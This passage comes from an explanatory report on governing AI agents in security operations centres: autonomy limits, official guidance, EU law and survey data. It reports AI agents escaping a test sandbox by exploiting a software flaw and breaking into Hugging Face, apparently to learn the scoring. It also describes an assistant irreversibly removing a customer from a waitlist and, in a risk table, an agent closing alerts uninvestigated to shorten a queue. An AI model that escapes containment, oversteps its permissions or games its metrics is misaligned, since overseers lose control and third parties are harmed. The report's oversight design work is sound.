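A centre can schedule a retest only if it knows the product has changed. Many products run on the vendor's servers, and the vendor may rent the model from another company. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking which third-party models a product depends on, partly to judge how exposed the product is to changes further up the supply chain. The contract can require advance notice of changes, a version number with every verdict and a period in which the old version remains available. If the vendor cannot keep the old version running, it can at least let customers try the new one in shadow mode first.

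The centre also needs its own way to notice when the AI changes. It can run a fixed set of private test cases every night and compare the verdicts with earlier ones. If an update altered 5 per cent of verdicts on cases like these, a set of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered verdict. Language models vary from run to run, so the centre first has to measure the normal variation over a few weeks. If two of the 60 verdicts usually differ from one night to the next and suddenly nine do, the model has probably changed, even if the vendor's version number is the same.

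When that happens, the gateway can return the AI to the supervised level for isolations and stop it from closing alerts until a replay is complete. The centre needs enough analysts on call to take over that work. Otherwise managers will be under pressure to keep an untested model running.

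## What official guidance and law require

Probably no law forbids a manager from keeping an untested model running. Government cyber agencies have published a lot of advice on AI agents, some of it about security operations, but most organisations don't have to follow it. The laws that apply mostly cover related matters, such as personal data, staff monitoring and deadlines for reporting incidents, rather than the AI's decisions themselves.

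Advice can still gain some legal weight. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires security measures that take account of the state of the art, and a regulator could use the agencies' guidance as evidence of what the state of the art is.

### The Five Eyes advice on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance mainly covers agents built on large language models, rather than fixed playbooks or simple scoring models.

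The agencies sort the risks into five groups. The SOC examples in the table are invented.

| Risk group | What goes wrong | Example in a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity | An attacker takes over a triage agent and uses its access to disable accounts |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for instance because software checks permissions only at start-up | An agent can still isolate servers after a supervisor has withdrawn that permission |
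| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to shorten the queue closes alerts without investigating them |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a malicious address and another blocks it |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which decision caused the result | Three agents contribute to a wrong isolation, and their logs don't show which one misread the evidence |

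The most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out agents for most SOC work, because security logs contain sensitive details such as who logged in, from where and what they opened. But in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate describes a SOC platform that uses AI to triage alerts from identity, endpoint, network and cloud data. The directorate accepts that many uses involve sensitive information and asks for controls such as minimal access. It doesn't say whether the platform uses agents, so the example only partly resolves the conflict.

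The joint guidance is also unclear about whether low-risk work is a permanent limit for agents or a starting point. Its introduction says "only" low-risk work, but it later recommends giving agents more independence in stages, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce it. Treating low-risk work as a starting point fits the whole document better, but a centre that does so needs test results to justify each expansion.

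The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the people who design or operate the system must decide when an action needs approval, and must not delegate that decision to the agent. Having the agent ask for help whenever it is unsure therefore does not meet the standard by itself, because the agent may be confidently wrong. At the conditional autonomy level, ordinary software should be able to check the limits on what the agent may do alone, such as the type of machine and the number already isolated. A rule that lets the agent act alone in "routine cases" does not meet the standard if the agent decides which cases are routine.

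The agencies also want a human to approve every high-impact action in advance. They recommend approval or review wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as when resetting systems or deleting critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest requiring several agents to agree, though this check is weak if the agents use the same model and read the same misleading log.

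### Can automatic containment satisfy both publications?

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* later in May, for security leaders. Its rules on human oversight seem to contradict each other. Under the first, a person should approve "high impact or state-changing actions". The next limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Isolating a laptop changes its state, so the first rule seems to require approval every time. But the second rule seems to let the AI make some changes alone, because only an action that changes something would need reversing.

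The most sensible reading is that a person can approve a narrow class of reversible actions in advance, but must approve each high-impact action individually. The table applies this reading and the joint guidance to FS-07, the firm's file server. Neither publication discusses the actions in the table, so the entries are interpretations.

| Automatic action | Joint Five Eyes guidance | Australian guidance |
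|---|---|---|
| Isolating an office laptop, with an hourly cap and a tested release | Acceptable if the organisation has assessed it as low-risk | Acceptable if a person has approved the rule in advance |
| Blocking remote administrator logins to FS-07 for an hour | Acceptable if the organisation has assessed it as low-risk | Acceptable if a person has approved the rule in advance |
| Isolating FS-07, which about 150 people use | Needs approval first | Needs approval first |
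| Permanently deleting a suspicious file | Needs approval first if the file could be important | Needs approval first |

Only a limited form of automatic containment can therefore satisfy both publications. Which actions can be automated depends heavily on what counts as high-impact, which neither publication defines by number of users or cost. The agencies tell organisations to classify actions by likely impact, likelihood and reversibility, but a careless organisation could call almost anything low-risk and claim to have followed the advice.

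A centre can also separate investigation from action. The agent could gather evidence and recommend a response, while a fixed playbook isolates laptops for a short list of reliable detections. If the agent can start the playbook, though, the centre should treat the isolation as the agent's action and apply the same limits.

The Australian guidance is stricter about recovery than about containment. AI may start automated recovery playbooks, but a person should approve destructive or irreversible changes, including restoring systems and rolling back data. This makes sense because restoring FS-07 from last night's backup could erase a morning's work, whereas isolating it would leave its files intact.

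### The test agents that reached Hugging Face

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated much of this advice in a notice of 24 July, after an incident at OpenAI. The company was testing the maximum hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. To get the test's solution, the models left their intended environment and connected to the internet, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data.

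METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a fuller account in August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, which differs slightly from the directorate's earlier explanation that they were looking for the solution.

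The directorate stresses that OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict dangerous cyber activity. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary SOC agent would break out of its limits, especially as OpenAI had given these models a hacking task. It is better evidence that software meant to contain an agent can have flaws its owners don't know about. A SOC's gateway could have such a flaw, so the centre should also limit what the agent could reach if the gateway failed.

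Some centres may want models with fewer safeguards, since a model that refuses to examine malware is little use in an investigation. A centre that gets access to one loses one of the protections the directorate relies on when it distinguishes the test from normal use. The notice recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and giving an agent more autonomy as confidence and assurance grow, which supports reading "low-risk" as a starting point.

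The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued another notice on 11 August after a much smaller incident. An AI assistant changed a gym-booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal, which would count as a delete on Zeltser's scale. The directorate used the case to warn individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

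### NIST's draft profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a more permissive approach in its draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, published on 16 December 2025 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

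For network changes started by AI, the draft proposes "human approval or policy-based checks". A gateway that enforces preapproved limits would meet that suggestion without anyone approving each isolation. The draft is stricter about triage, where it includes human review and validation to ensure an appropriate response. It also proposes that people check the AI's estimate of how far an incident has spread against reliable data. A wrong estimate could lead the centre to isolate one computer when the attacker controls ten.

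Megas and colleagues advise centres to prepare for failures of their defensive AI by deciding beforehand what would make them roll back an AI component, and by making sure they can quickly remove a compromised agent's privileges. They also recommend reserving computing capacity for defensive AI during incidents, because an attack that floods the centre with alerts could otherwise slow the AI when analysts need it most.

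NIST's draft profile is not final. The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST held further working sessions in April and May. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page's new name replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the draft keeps the old title. A centre can use the draft as a checklist, but should not write a contract that requires compliance with particular clauses, because their wording may change.

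### Factories, power stations and water works

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks. On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries (the Five Eyes members, Germany and the Netherlands) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Like the other guidance, the principles are advice to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

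CISA and its partners include among the main risks models of a physical process that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety procedures. For example, an AI that learned a cooling pump's normal behaviour in winter could mistake the pump's faster running in summer for sabotage. If the AI then isolates the pump's controller, the operators may lose the ability to adjust the cooling, and an overheating tank could injure people.

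The threshold calculation used for the laptop does not work here, because no one can sensibly put a cost on an explosion or a town without clean water. Reconnecting the controller a minute later may not help if the process has already become unsafe. An AI monitoring such a plant should therefore alert the control room and leave any shutdown to the plant's safety systems and trained operators. It may still be able to isolate an office laptop on the same site if engineers have checked that no industrial system depends on it.

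### When the EU AI Act treats a SOC's AI as high-risk

The EU AI Act is binding, and it applies its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. A system can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes critical infrastructure and employment.

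The infrastructure entry covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components, so an AI used only to defend a power company against cyberattacks may fall outside the entry. A recital guides how courts interpret the Act but isn't itself binding.

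Under this reading, an AI that triages alerts and isolates infected computers at a power company would normally not be high-risk on that ground. The exclusion covers only AI intended "solely" for security, so it no longer clearly applies if the vendor also intends the AI to detect dangerous pressure and close a valve. Because the test concerns the AI's purpose rather than the harm it could do, a tool intended only for security could fall outside the high-risk class even if it might endanger people by cutting off a control room.

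Some SOCs' tools are more likely to fall under the employment entry in Annex III, which includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of people at work. The vendor of a tool that looks for stolen passwords can reasonably argue that it doesn't evaluate staff, because it watches accounts mainly to find intruders. That argument is weaker for an insider-threat product that scores each employee's behaviour. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, as such a product probably does.

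An employer can also make a security tool high-risk by using its risk scores to judge employees' performance, which changes the tool's intended purpose. Under Article 25, the employer then takes on the legal duties of a provider, which are much heavier than a user's.

Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and inform affected workers before using it in the workplace. The provider must design the system so that overseers can stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

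These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, which include those that monitor staff. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Account suspension and staff monitoring under the GDPR

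The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most SOCs that monitor people in the EU, because user names, network addresses and login times are usually personal data. Recital 49 recognises processing personal data for network security as a legitimate interest, provided it is strictly necessary and proportionate. An AI may therefore compare an accounts clerk's 03:12 login with her usual hours. Reading all her private messages for signs of discontent would be much harder to justify.

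Employers have to tell staff what they monitor and why. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, Article 35 of the GDPR requires an assessment before it begins, and systematic monitoring of employees is a common reason for one. National employment law can add duties. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

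Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal effect on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Whether an automatic suspension meets that test depends mostly on its consequences. Asking a clerk for a second proof of identity almost certainly doesn't meet it. Disabling her work account for 20 minutes until an analyst reviews the case probably doesn't either. A delivery driver who loses access to the app he earns his living through, with no review for a week, has a much stronger case that Article 22 applies.

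If Article 22 applies, the decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a poor choice at work because employees can seldom refuse freely. Recital 71 mentions the security and reliability of a service among the purposes for which a law may authorise such decisions, but security alone is not a ground without such a law. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

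An analyst's approval removes a decision from the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR only if the analyst really makes the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered cases in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a security vendor's automated verdict might count as the decision if its customers nearly always follow it.

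Approval from an on-call lead who spends ten seconds on each of 200 suspensions in a shift would be weak legal protection. Where speed matters, it is better to suspend the account first and have an analyst review the decision within minutes, with authority to reverse it. The account holder also needs a phone number to call, because they cannot complain by email while locked out.

### Incident decisions and deadlines

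Several laws require organisations to report serious attacks, and using AI for triage doesn't extend the reporting deadlines. The EU's NIS2 directive, which applies through national laws, covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. EU financial firms follow the reporting rules in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of those in NIS2. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a disclosure rule for listed companies in 2023.

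| Rule | First deadline | What starts the clock | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 72 hours | The organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Further details as they emerge |
| NIS2 | 24 hours | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | A fuller notice within 72 hours of becoming aware and a final report a month after that notice |
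| DORA | Four hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after the firm became aware of the incident | The firm classifies the incident as major | An intermediate report within 72 hours, then a final report within a month |
| US disclosure rule | Four business days | The company determines that the incident is material to investors | An update if required information was missing |

A company that becomes aware of a significant incident at 04:27 on a Tuesday must send its NIS2 warning by 04:27 on Wednesday and report any personal data breach by the same time on Friday. If it is listed in the US and decides on Thursday that the incident is material, it has until the following Wednesday to tell investors.

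The AI can help collect facts for these reports, but its severity score doesn't settle the legal questions. Under the US rule, an incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Ransomware on 30 old laptops might get a high score but mean little to investors, who could care a great deal about the quiet theft of one merger plan. The company must make this judgement without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. Megas and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which notices AI may send alone, and say those with legal implications may need human review first.

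Responsibility also stays with the organisation. NIS2 requires the organisation's management to approve and oversee security measures, and allows managers to be held liable for breaches of that duty. DORA gives a financial firm's management ultimate responsibility for technology risk. The firm may pay a supplier to file its incident reports but remains fully responsible for them, so an AI vendor's error would probably not excuse a missed deadline.

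The laws are less clear about when an organisation becomes aware of a breach through its AI. European data protection regulators say awareness begins when the organisation is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. Suppose the AI reports a confirmed theft of customer data at 03:20 on Saturday and nobody reads the report until Monday morning. The company could argue that it became aware on Monday, but a regulator might reply that the company's system had confirmed the breach two days earlier. It is safer to count the notification deadline from the AI's report and to page a person whenever the AI finds a likely breach.

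If the AI wrongly closes the alert, the reporting period has probably not started, but the organisation may have to explain why its monitoring failed. A regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2024 to implement NIS2 is unusually specific about monitoring. Cloud companies and providers of outsourced security services, among others, must automate their monitoring as far as feasible and carry it out in a way that minimises both false positives and false negatives. A provider that never samples its closed alerts would struggle to show that it minimises false negatives.

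A mistake by the AI can also be a reportable incident. NIS2's definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of data or services, whether or not an attacker caused them. If an agent wrongly isolates a hospital server and severely disrupts care, the hospital may have to report the isolation. It might also have to consider whether the loss of access to patients' records was a personal data breach.

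### What the rules leave open

DORA comes closest to addressing automatic containment directly. Under Article 9, a financial firm's network management may include automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during a cyberattack. The provision therefore clearly allows for isolation without a person's approval. It doesn't mention AI, or set a required level of certainty or a limit on how many machines may be isolated.

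None of the laws discussed here sets such limits or specifies whether an AI may close an alert that no person has read. The guidance also handles closure poorly, because its tests suit actions that visibly change something. Closing an alert is narrow, an organisation can approve it in advance, and an analyst can reverse it with one click, so it would easily pass the Australian test. Yet a wrongly closed alert can do far more harm than a wrongly isolated laptop. A centre could follow the guidance fully and supervise every isolation, but still let the AI close alerts about real attacks that nobody has read.

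These rules also don't settle who pays for a mistaken isolation. If an outsourced SOC's agent wrongly takes a shop's payment server offline and the shop loses sales, its claim will depend largely on its contract. If the contract promises fast containment but doesn't name the systems the provider may isolate, the two sides will be left to argue over whether the provider was allowed to isolate the server.

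## Who owns the rules, and how many centres have written them

A shop can list in a contract the systems that an outsourced SOC may isolate, but somebody has to know which systems belong on the list. The provider doesn't know which tills can go offline on a Saturday, and the shop's own security staff may not know either. A company that runs its own SOC has the same problem, so it has to divide the work of writing and maintaining the rules among several people.

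### Who decides what

The table shows one way to divide the work, using the payment server from the earlier examples.

| Role | Responsibility | For the payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Security leader | Owns the policy and decides which kinds of action the AI may take | Bans agents from isolating it |
| Business owner | States which systems staff may interrupt, when and for how long | The finance director says that payments can stop for ten minutes, but never on payday |
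| Workflow owner | Answers for what the AI does in one workflow | The SOC manager answers for all isolations |
| Engineers | Build the limits into software and test them | They ask the gateway to isolate the server and check that it refuses |
| Reviewer | Compares the written rules with the settings and the AI's record | An auditor finds that the ban still covers only the old server |

Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* is a register of such decisions, with one row for each workflow in which a mistake by the AI would be damaging or hard to reverse. The security leader owns the register. Each row names an accountable person, and only that person may give the AI more autonomy in that workflow. Zeltser attaches this duty to a job title so that it passes to the next person in the job.

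The security provider Vijilan would involve somebody more senior. Its *Governing Autonomous Response* treats automatic action as a business risk that an accountable executive has to accept. The two approaches are compatible, since an executive can allow the AI to isolate laptops without approval and the SOC manager can then set the limits. But the manager shouldn't be the only judge of the results, so a reviewer from outside the team can count the mistakes before the manager decides whether to renew the permission.

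De La Cruz and colleagues divide accountability among seven roles, including separate leads for threat intelligence and AI governance. A centre with four analysts can't give each role to a different person. One person can hold several, but somebody else, perhaps someone from the IT department or an outside auditor, should do the review.

### A register entry for isolating laptops

The entry below uses the columns of Zeltser's matrix and the gateway limits described earlier. The details are invented.

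| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Isolating office laptops after a high-confidence EDR detection |
| Autonomy by action class | **Read:** independent. **Write:** conditional, up to five laptops an hour across all incidents. **Send:** conditional, one fixed text message to the laptop's user. **Delete:** manual, so analysts end processes and quarantine files themselves |
| Accountable person | The SOC manager, with the on-call lead covering nights and weekends |
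| Gate | The on-call lead approves the isolation of any server or unlisted machine, and may raise the hourly cap to 40 for four hours. The help desk or any analyst can release a laptop. An analyst reviews every isolation by the next working day |
| Residual risk and safeguard | Mistakes could stop five people an hour from working, for up to two hours each. Every isolation pages the on-call lead, the help desk can release a laptop within minutes, and the gateway releases it after two hours unless somebody extends the isolation |
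| Review trigger and expiry | Isolation returns to the supervised level after a third needless isolation among the last 50, a requested release that takes over 30 minutes, or a change of model. The row expires on 14 April 2027 |

The text message needs its own permission because the laptop's user is outside the team that runs the agent. If messages needed approval, every isolation that included one would need approval too. Fixed wording keeps the risk low enough to send messages without approval.

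Zeltser's own sample row returns isolation to the supervised level after two false isolations in a quarter. This rule is easy to remember, but its effect depends on how many laptops the agent isolates, so a more accurate agent can lose its autonomy more often than a less accurate one. An agent that isolates 200 laptops a quarter and is wrong 1 per cent of the time would make at least two mistakes in about 60 per cent of quarters. An agent that isolates only 15 and is wrong 10 per cent of the time would do so in about 45 per cent.

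Counting mistakes among the last 50 isolations avoids this. An agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has an 89 per cent chance of making at least three mistakes in 50. For an agent that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance is just over 1 per cent. The rule can also take effect before the fiftieth isolation if the third mistake has already happened.

When a row expires, Zeltser lowers every permission above the supervised level to that level until the accountable person renews the row. This includes reads, so an analyst would have to approve each search. He intends the inconvenience to prompt a quick renewal, but it could nearly halt a SOC's work. An agent that handles 30 cases in a shift, with 20 searches each, would send 600 approval requests. It would be safer to let searches continue for a few weeks after expiry and require approval only for isolations and messages. The expiry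 date should also be an ordinary working day (14 April 2027 is a Wednesday), when the manager is likely to be available.

The entry is useful only if somebody can enforce it. According to Zeltser, few products can require approval for one class of action while letting another run without it. If an EDR product grants isolation and process termination as a single permission, the gateway has to block process termination. Where neither software nor a manual check can enforce a permission as written, he advises lowering it to a level the centre can enforce. An agent that also removes phishing emails needs a separate identity for that work. Otherwise, it could use the broader permissions of one workflow in the other.

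### Changing and suspending the rules

Reducing an agent's autonomy should be quick, and increasing it should require evidence and a second person. Suppose the finance department moves payments to a new server. The finance director tells the SOC, an engineer adds the server to the protected list, and a colleague checks the edit. An automated test then sends the gateway requests to isolate the old server and the new one, and the change goes live only if the gateway rejects both.

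De La Cruz and colleagues recommend managing prompts, policies and search templates like other software. Automatic checks would block any release that disables an approval rule or lacks rollback instructions. AI coding tools would be allowed to propose changes but not to merge or deploy them. Without that restriction, an agent could propose wider limits for itself and then approve them.

After an analyst uses the stop switch, the SOC manager should decide within a day or so whether to change the register. Otherwise the switch may stay on for months, or a supervisor may turn it off before anyone has found the cause.

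Some emergencies, such as ransomware on 40 laptops, require a higher cap on isolations. Only the accountable person may widen a permission, so without advance authority the on-call lead would have to wake the SOC manager. The entry above gives the lead that authority, but only for up to 40 laptops and four hours. The gateway should restore the old cap automatically, because staff may forget after a night of handling the incident.

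### Reviewing a mistake by the AI

When a mistake is serious enough to trigger a review, Zeltser suggests asking whether the entry described the risk wrongly, the safeguard failed, or the organisation had accepted that harm. For example, the agent might isolate a sales manager's laptop because the IT department has installed a new remote-support program.

- If the help desk releases the laptop in five minutes, the firm has suffered a harm it had accepted, and the case counts towards the limit of three.
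- If the release takes 90 minutes because nobody on shift knows how to do it, the safeguard has failed. Isolations should need approval until the help desk has passed a test.
- If the laptop also controls the warehouse's label printer, the entry was wrong to assume that one isolation stops one person from working. Engineers should look for other laptops with a similar second use.

In all three cases, somebody should also ask why the SOC didn't know about the new program. Lowering the agent's autonomy would not fix that, and an analyst with the same information might have made the same mistake.

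A decision to lower an agent's autonomy also takes effect only when the software changes. If the third needless isolation happens on a Monday, the manager decides on Thursday and the engineers change the gateway the following Wednesday, the agent keeps the permission nine days too long. Zeltser recommends measuring both delays. The gateway could remove them by requiring approval as soon as a reviewer records the third mistake.

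Automatic closure of alerts needs its own row. Nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, so the trigger might be a single missed attack found in the daily sample of closures.

### Approving AI in stages

De La Cruz and colleagues developed their framework through design science, in which researchers build something to solve an organisation's problem and then evaluate it. They produced a design for the broker described earlier, which checks an AI's searches before running them, and a process for approving its use.

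An engineering review board controls that process. The first gate allows an offline trial with synthetic data once the design and data boundaries are documented. The second allows a shadow-mode pilot on limited live data, and requires read-only access, trained analysts and agreed measures of success. The third allows controlled production use if the pilot's results, costs and audit logs are satisfactory and somebody has accepted the remaining risk. If teams disagree about who owns a policy or who handles an escalation, the board blocks the move to the next stage until they agree.

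The board also has conditions for stopping, including missing audit logs, unstable costs, an inability to roll back and any ability to change live systems. A board that followed the framework strictly could therefore never approve automatic laptop isolation, which De La Cruz and colleagues leave to separate rules. A SOC can still use the gates, but it has to add tests of containment and release.

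The evaluation is mostly a plan. De La Cruz and colleagues propose an offline benchmark, a replay of past incidents, simulated attacks, a shadow-mode pilot and limited production use. They would compare the broker with searches written by analysts, a fixed library of searches and an AI with no broker. They would also remove one control at a time to see what gets worse. For instance, removing the approved templates should lead to broader searches and more policy violations.

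For the first stage, the paper sets targets that at least 95 per cent of searches use valid table and column names, every search has a time limit, and every unsafe request planted by the testers is blocked. It reports no results from these stages and claims only that the design is plausible and ready for a controlled pilot. It warns managers not to use early technical tests to justify staff cuts or automated response.

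The process may also be too heavy for many centres. The minimum package for putting a search-only AI into production has fourteen items, including two diagrams, a cost estimate and a training plan. Zeltser suggests starting with two or three rows for the permissions an AI already has, which is more realistic for a small team but produces much less evidence about whether those permissions are safe.

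### When another company runs the SOC

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that continuous monitoring is among the functions organisations most often outsource. Many use a provider for first-line triage, or for nights and weekends, when the customer has the fewest people available to approve an isolation or notice a wrong one.

The provider and the customer also face different costs. With the earlier figures for the payment server, the customer would want the AI to act alone only when the probability of an attack is above 40 per cent. Suppose the provider owes the customer $1,000 for a needless isolation and $9,000 for a late one. The same formula gives the provider a threshold of

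1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000) = 10 per cent

At a probability of 20 per cent, isolating the server would be in the provider's financial interest but against the customer's. If the contract penalised only delay, the provider's threshold would be zero. To correct this, the payments should be in roughly the same ratio as the customer's losses, but they don't have to cover those losses in full. In this example, a $6,000 payment for a needless isolation would raise the provider's threshold to 40 per cent.

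The table gives examples of what a shop could agree with its provider.

| Question for the contract | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What may the provider isolate without asking? | Office laptops, up to five an hour, but never tills or the payment server |
| Who approves other actions? | The shop's duty manager, by phone. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the provider may block remote administrator logins |
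| Who can release a machine? | The shop's help desk, using its own account |
| When may the provider change the AI? | After 30 days' notice, except for urgent security fixes. The shop can require approval for all isolations at any time |
| What records does the shop receive? | Every isolation and a random sample of closed alerts, with the evidence for each |
| Who pays for mistakes? | The provider pays a fixed sum for each needless isolation and another for each late one |

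The help desk's own account matters because one faulty detection can affect all of a provider's customers at once. If five laptops are wrongly isolated at each of 200 customers, the provider has 1,000 to release, and the shop's may be near the end of the queue.

Providers can offer different rules to different customers. The vendor D3 Security's page *Four Autonomy Modes. One Audit Trail* advertises a platform on which a provider can choose how independently the AI works for each customer. Customers still have to check what the provider has chosen. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports that 69 per cent of the organisations surveyed assess the AI risks of outside suppliers, but 47 per cent trust vendors to manage those risks without an audit, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Bromiley points out that some organisations both assess the risks and trust vendors without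 an audit, and suspects that their assessments are mostly form-filling.

### How many centres have rules

No survey described here gives the share of centres with written rules for what AI may isolate, disable or close, but several from 2026 covered related questions. They include the two SANS surveys, one that the research firm ViB ran for Prophet Security, and one that the security company Rapid7 commissioned from the analyst firm Omdia and describes in *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) also reports results from SOC-CMM, which publishes a model that centres use to assess their own maturity.

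| Source | Who answered | Sponsor or publisher | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley | 444 people working in monitoring or security operations | Sponsors include Horizon3.ai | Whether AI or machine learning is a defined part of SOC operations | 36% yes, 43% use it outside the defined workflow |
| Bromiley | 536 IT and security staff whose organisations use or plan to use AI | Backslash | Policy on generative AI for security tasks | 41% use it under strict policy, 39% informally without a policy, 13% want to use it but don't yet |
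| Prophet Security | 250 security leaders and practitioners | Prophet Security | How people check AI verdicts | 57% review every verdict before closure |
| Prophet Security | The same survey | Prophet Security | What the AI may do | 30% automate low-risk actions |
| Rapid7 | 500 security professionals | Rapid7 | Results of using AI | 97% report positive outcomes |
| The Hacker News | About 200 SOCs | SOC-CMM | Value that AI has delivered | 10% excellent, 19% good, 71% some or none |

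In the SOC survey, 79 per cent of respondents use AI, 36 per cent as part of a defined workflow and 43 per cent outside one. SANS (2026) describes this as 79 per cent of SOCs, but individuals answered the questions, and several could work at the same centre. Crowley concludes that the 43 per cent use AI without structure, governance or systematic validation. That may often be true, but the question did not cover governance. An analyst might paste log lines into a chatbot outside any workflow and still have to follow a strict company policy. A defined workflow could also require analysts to use an AI tool without limiting what the tool may do.

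The AI survey's question about policy is more relevant. Among people whose organisations already use generative AI for security tasks, 51 per cent said they do so under strict policy. But only about a tenth of the survey's respondents were SOC analysts, and the tasks included writing code and training materials. A policy against pasting customer data into a chatbot would count, even if it set no rules for containment. Bromiley, who wrote the report, works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs.

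In the same survey, 36 per cent of practitioners reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 50 per cent of the 57 senior leaders. The practitioners' figure is separate from the 36 per cent in the SOC survey. Bromiley sees the gap between the groups as a real difference in perception, because both answered the same question. With so few leaders, though, their figure alone has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The two groups may also work for different organisations, so both could be describing their own employers accurately.

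### How far centres trust AI to act

Prophet Security's figures on review and autonomy appear to cover only the 40 per cent of respondents who already run AI in their SOC, or about 100 people. Forty-four per cent have the AI recommend actions that a person then carries out, and 13 per cent limit it to read-only triage. Thirty per cent automate low-risk actions, and 13 per cent also automate medium-risk ones. Nobody reported full autonomy without supervision.

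The 43 per cent who automate some actions and the 57 per cent who review every verdict may overlap, even though the figures add up to 100. The review takes place before an alert is closed, which could be after the AI has acted. If an agent isolated a laptop at 03:22 and an analyst reviewed the verdict at 09:00, the centre would belong to both groups. Respondents could also name several ways of checking the AI. Senior analysts check a sample at 40 per cent, 19 per cent rely on the vendor's accuracy figures and 5 per cent have no formal process.

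Other surveys give different figures for autonomy because their questions differ. In Bromiley's survey, 7 per cent of those using AI called their deployment fully autonomous, with very little oversight. Darktrace's figure of 14 per cent was for AI that could act independently in the SOC. Both figures are consistent with Prophet's zero, since "very little oversight" still means some oversight, and a tool that acts independently may have strict limits.

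Bromiley also reports that 49 per cent of respondents were confident in AI to classify threats without human review. The share was 37 per cent for triage and 30 per cent for confirming that a threat is real. The last two figures are hard to reconcile, because triage includes deciding whether an alert matters. Some respondents may trust AI to rank alerts but not to close them, which would be sensible.

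*A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* (Robbins, 2026), a blog post for the automation vendor Swimlane, claims that only 37 per cent of respondents trust AI. Robbins gets this number by subtracting from 100 the 63 per cent who reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. But people can trust a tool for some tasks after finding serious faults in it, and may not trust it at all even if they have found none.

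Reports of mistakes are also hard to interpret without knowing how much people use the AI, because 21 bad answers would be terrible out of 50 but very good out of 50,000. About two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents said that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9 per cent said it had happened more than 20 times.

In Omdia's survey, 97 per cent of respondents report positive outcomes from AI, while 71 per cent of SOC-CMM's report some value or none. Both results can be true, because a centre where AI saves each analyst ten minutes a day could report a positive outcome in one survey and "some value" in the other. The SOC-CMM figure combines "some" and "none", so it doesn't show how many centres got no value from AI. The SOC-CMM results are respondents' opinions, although The Hacker News calls them an objective benchmark. Rapid7, which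 sells security services that use AI, paid for Omdia's survey but calls it independent (Rapid7, 2026).

### Written rules and enforced rules

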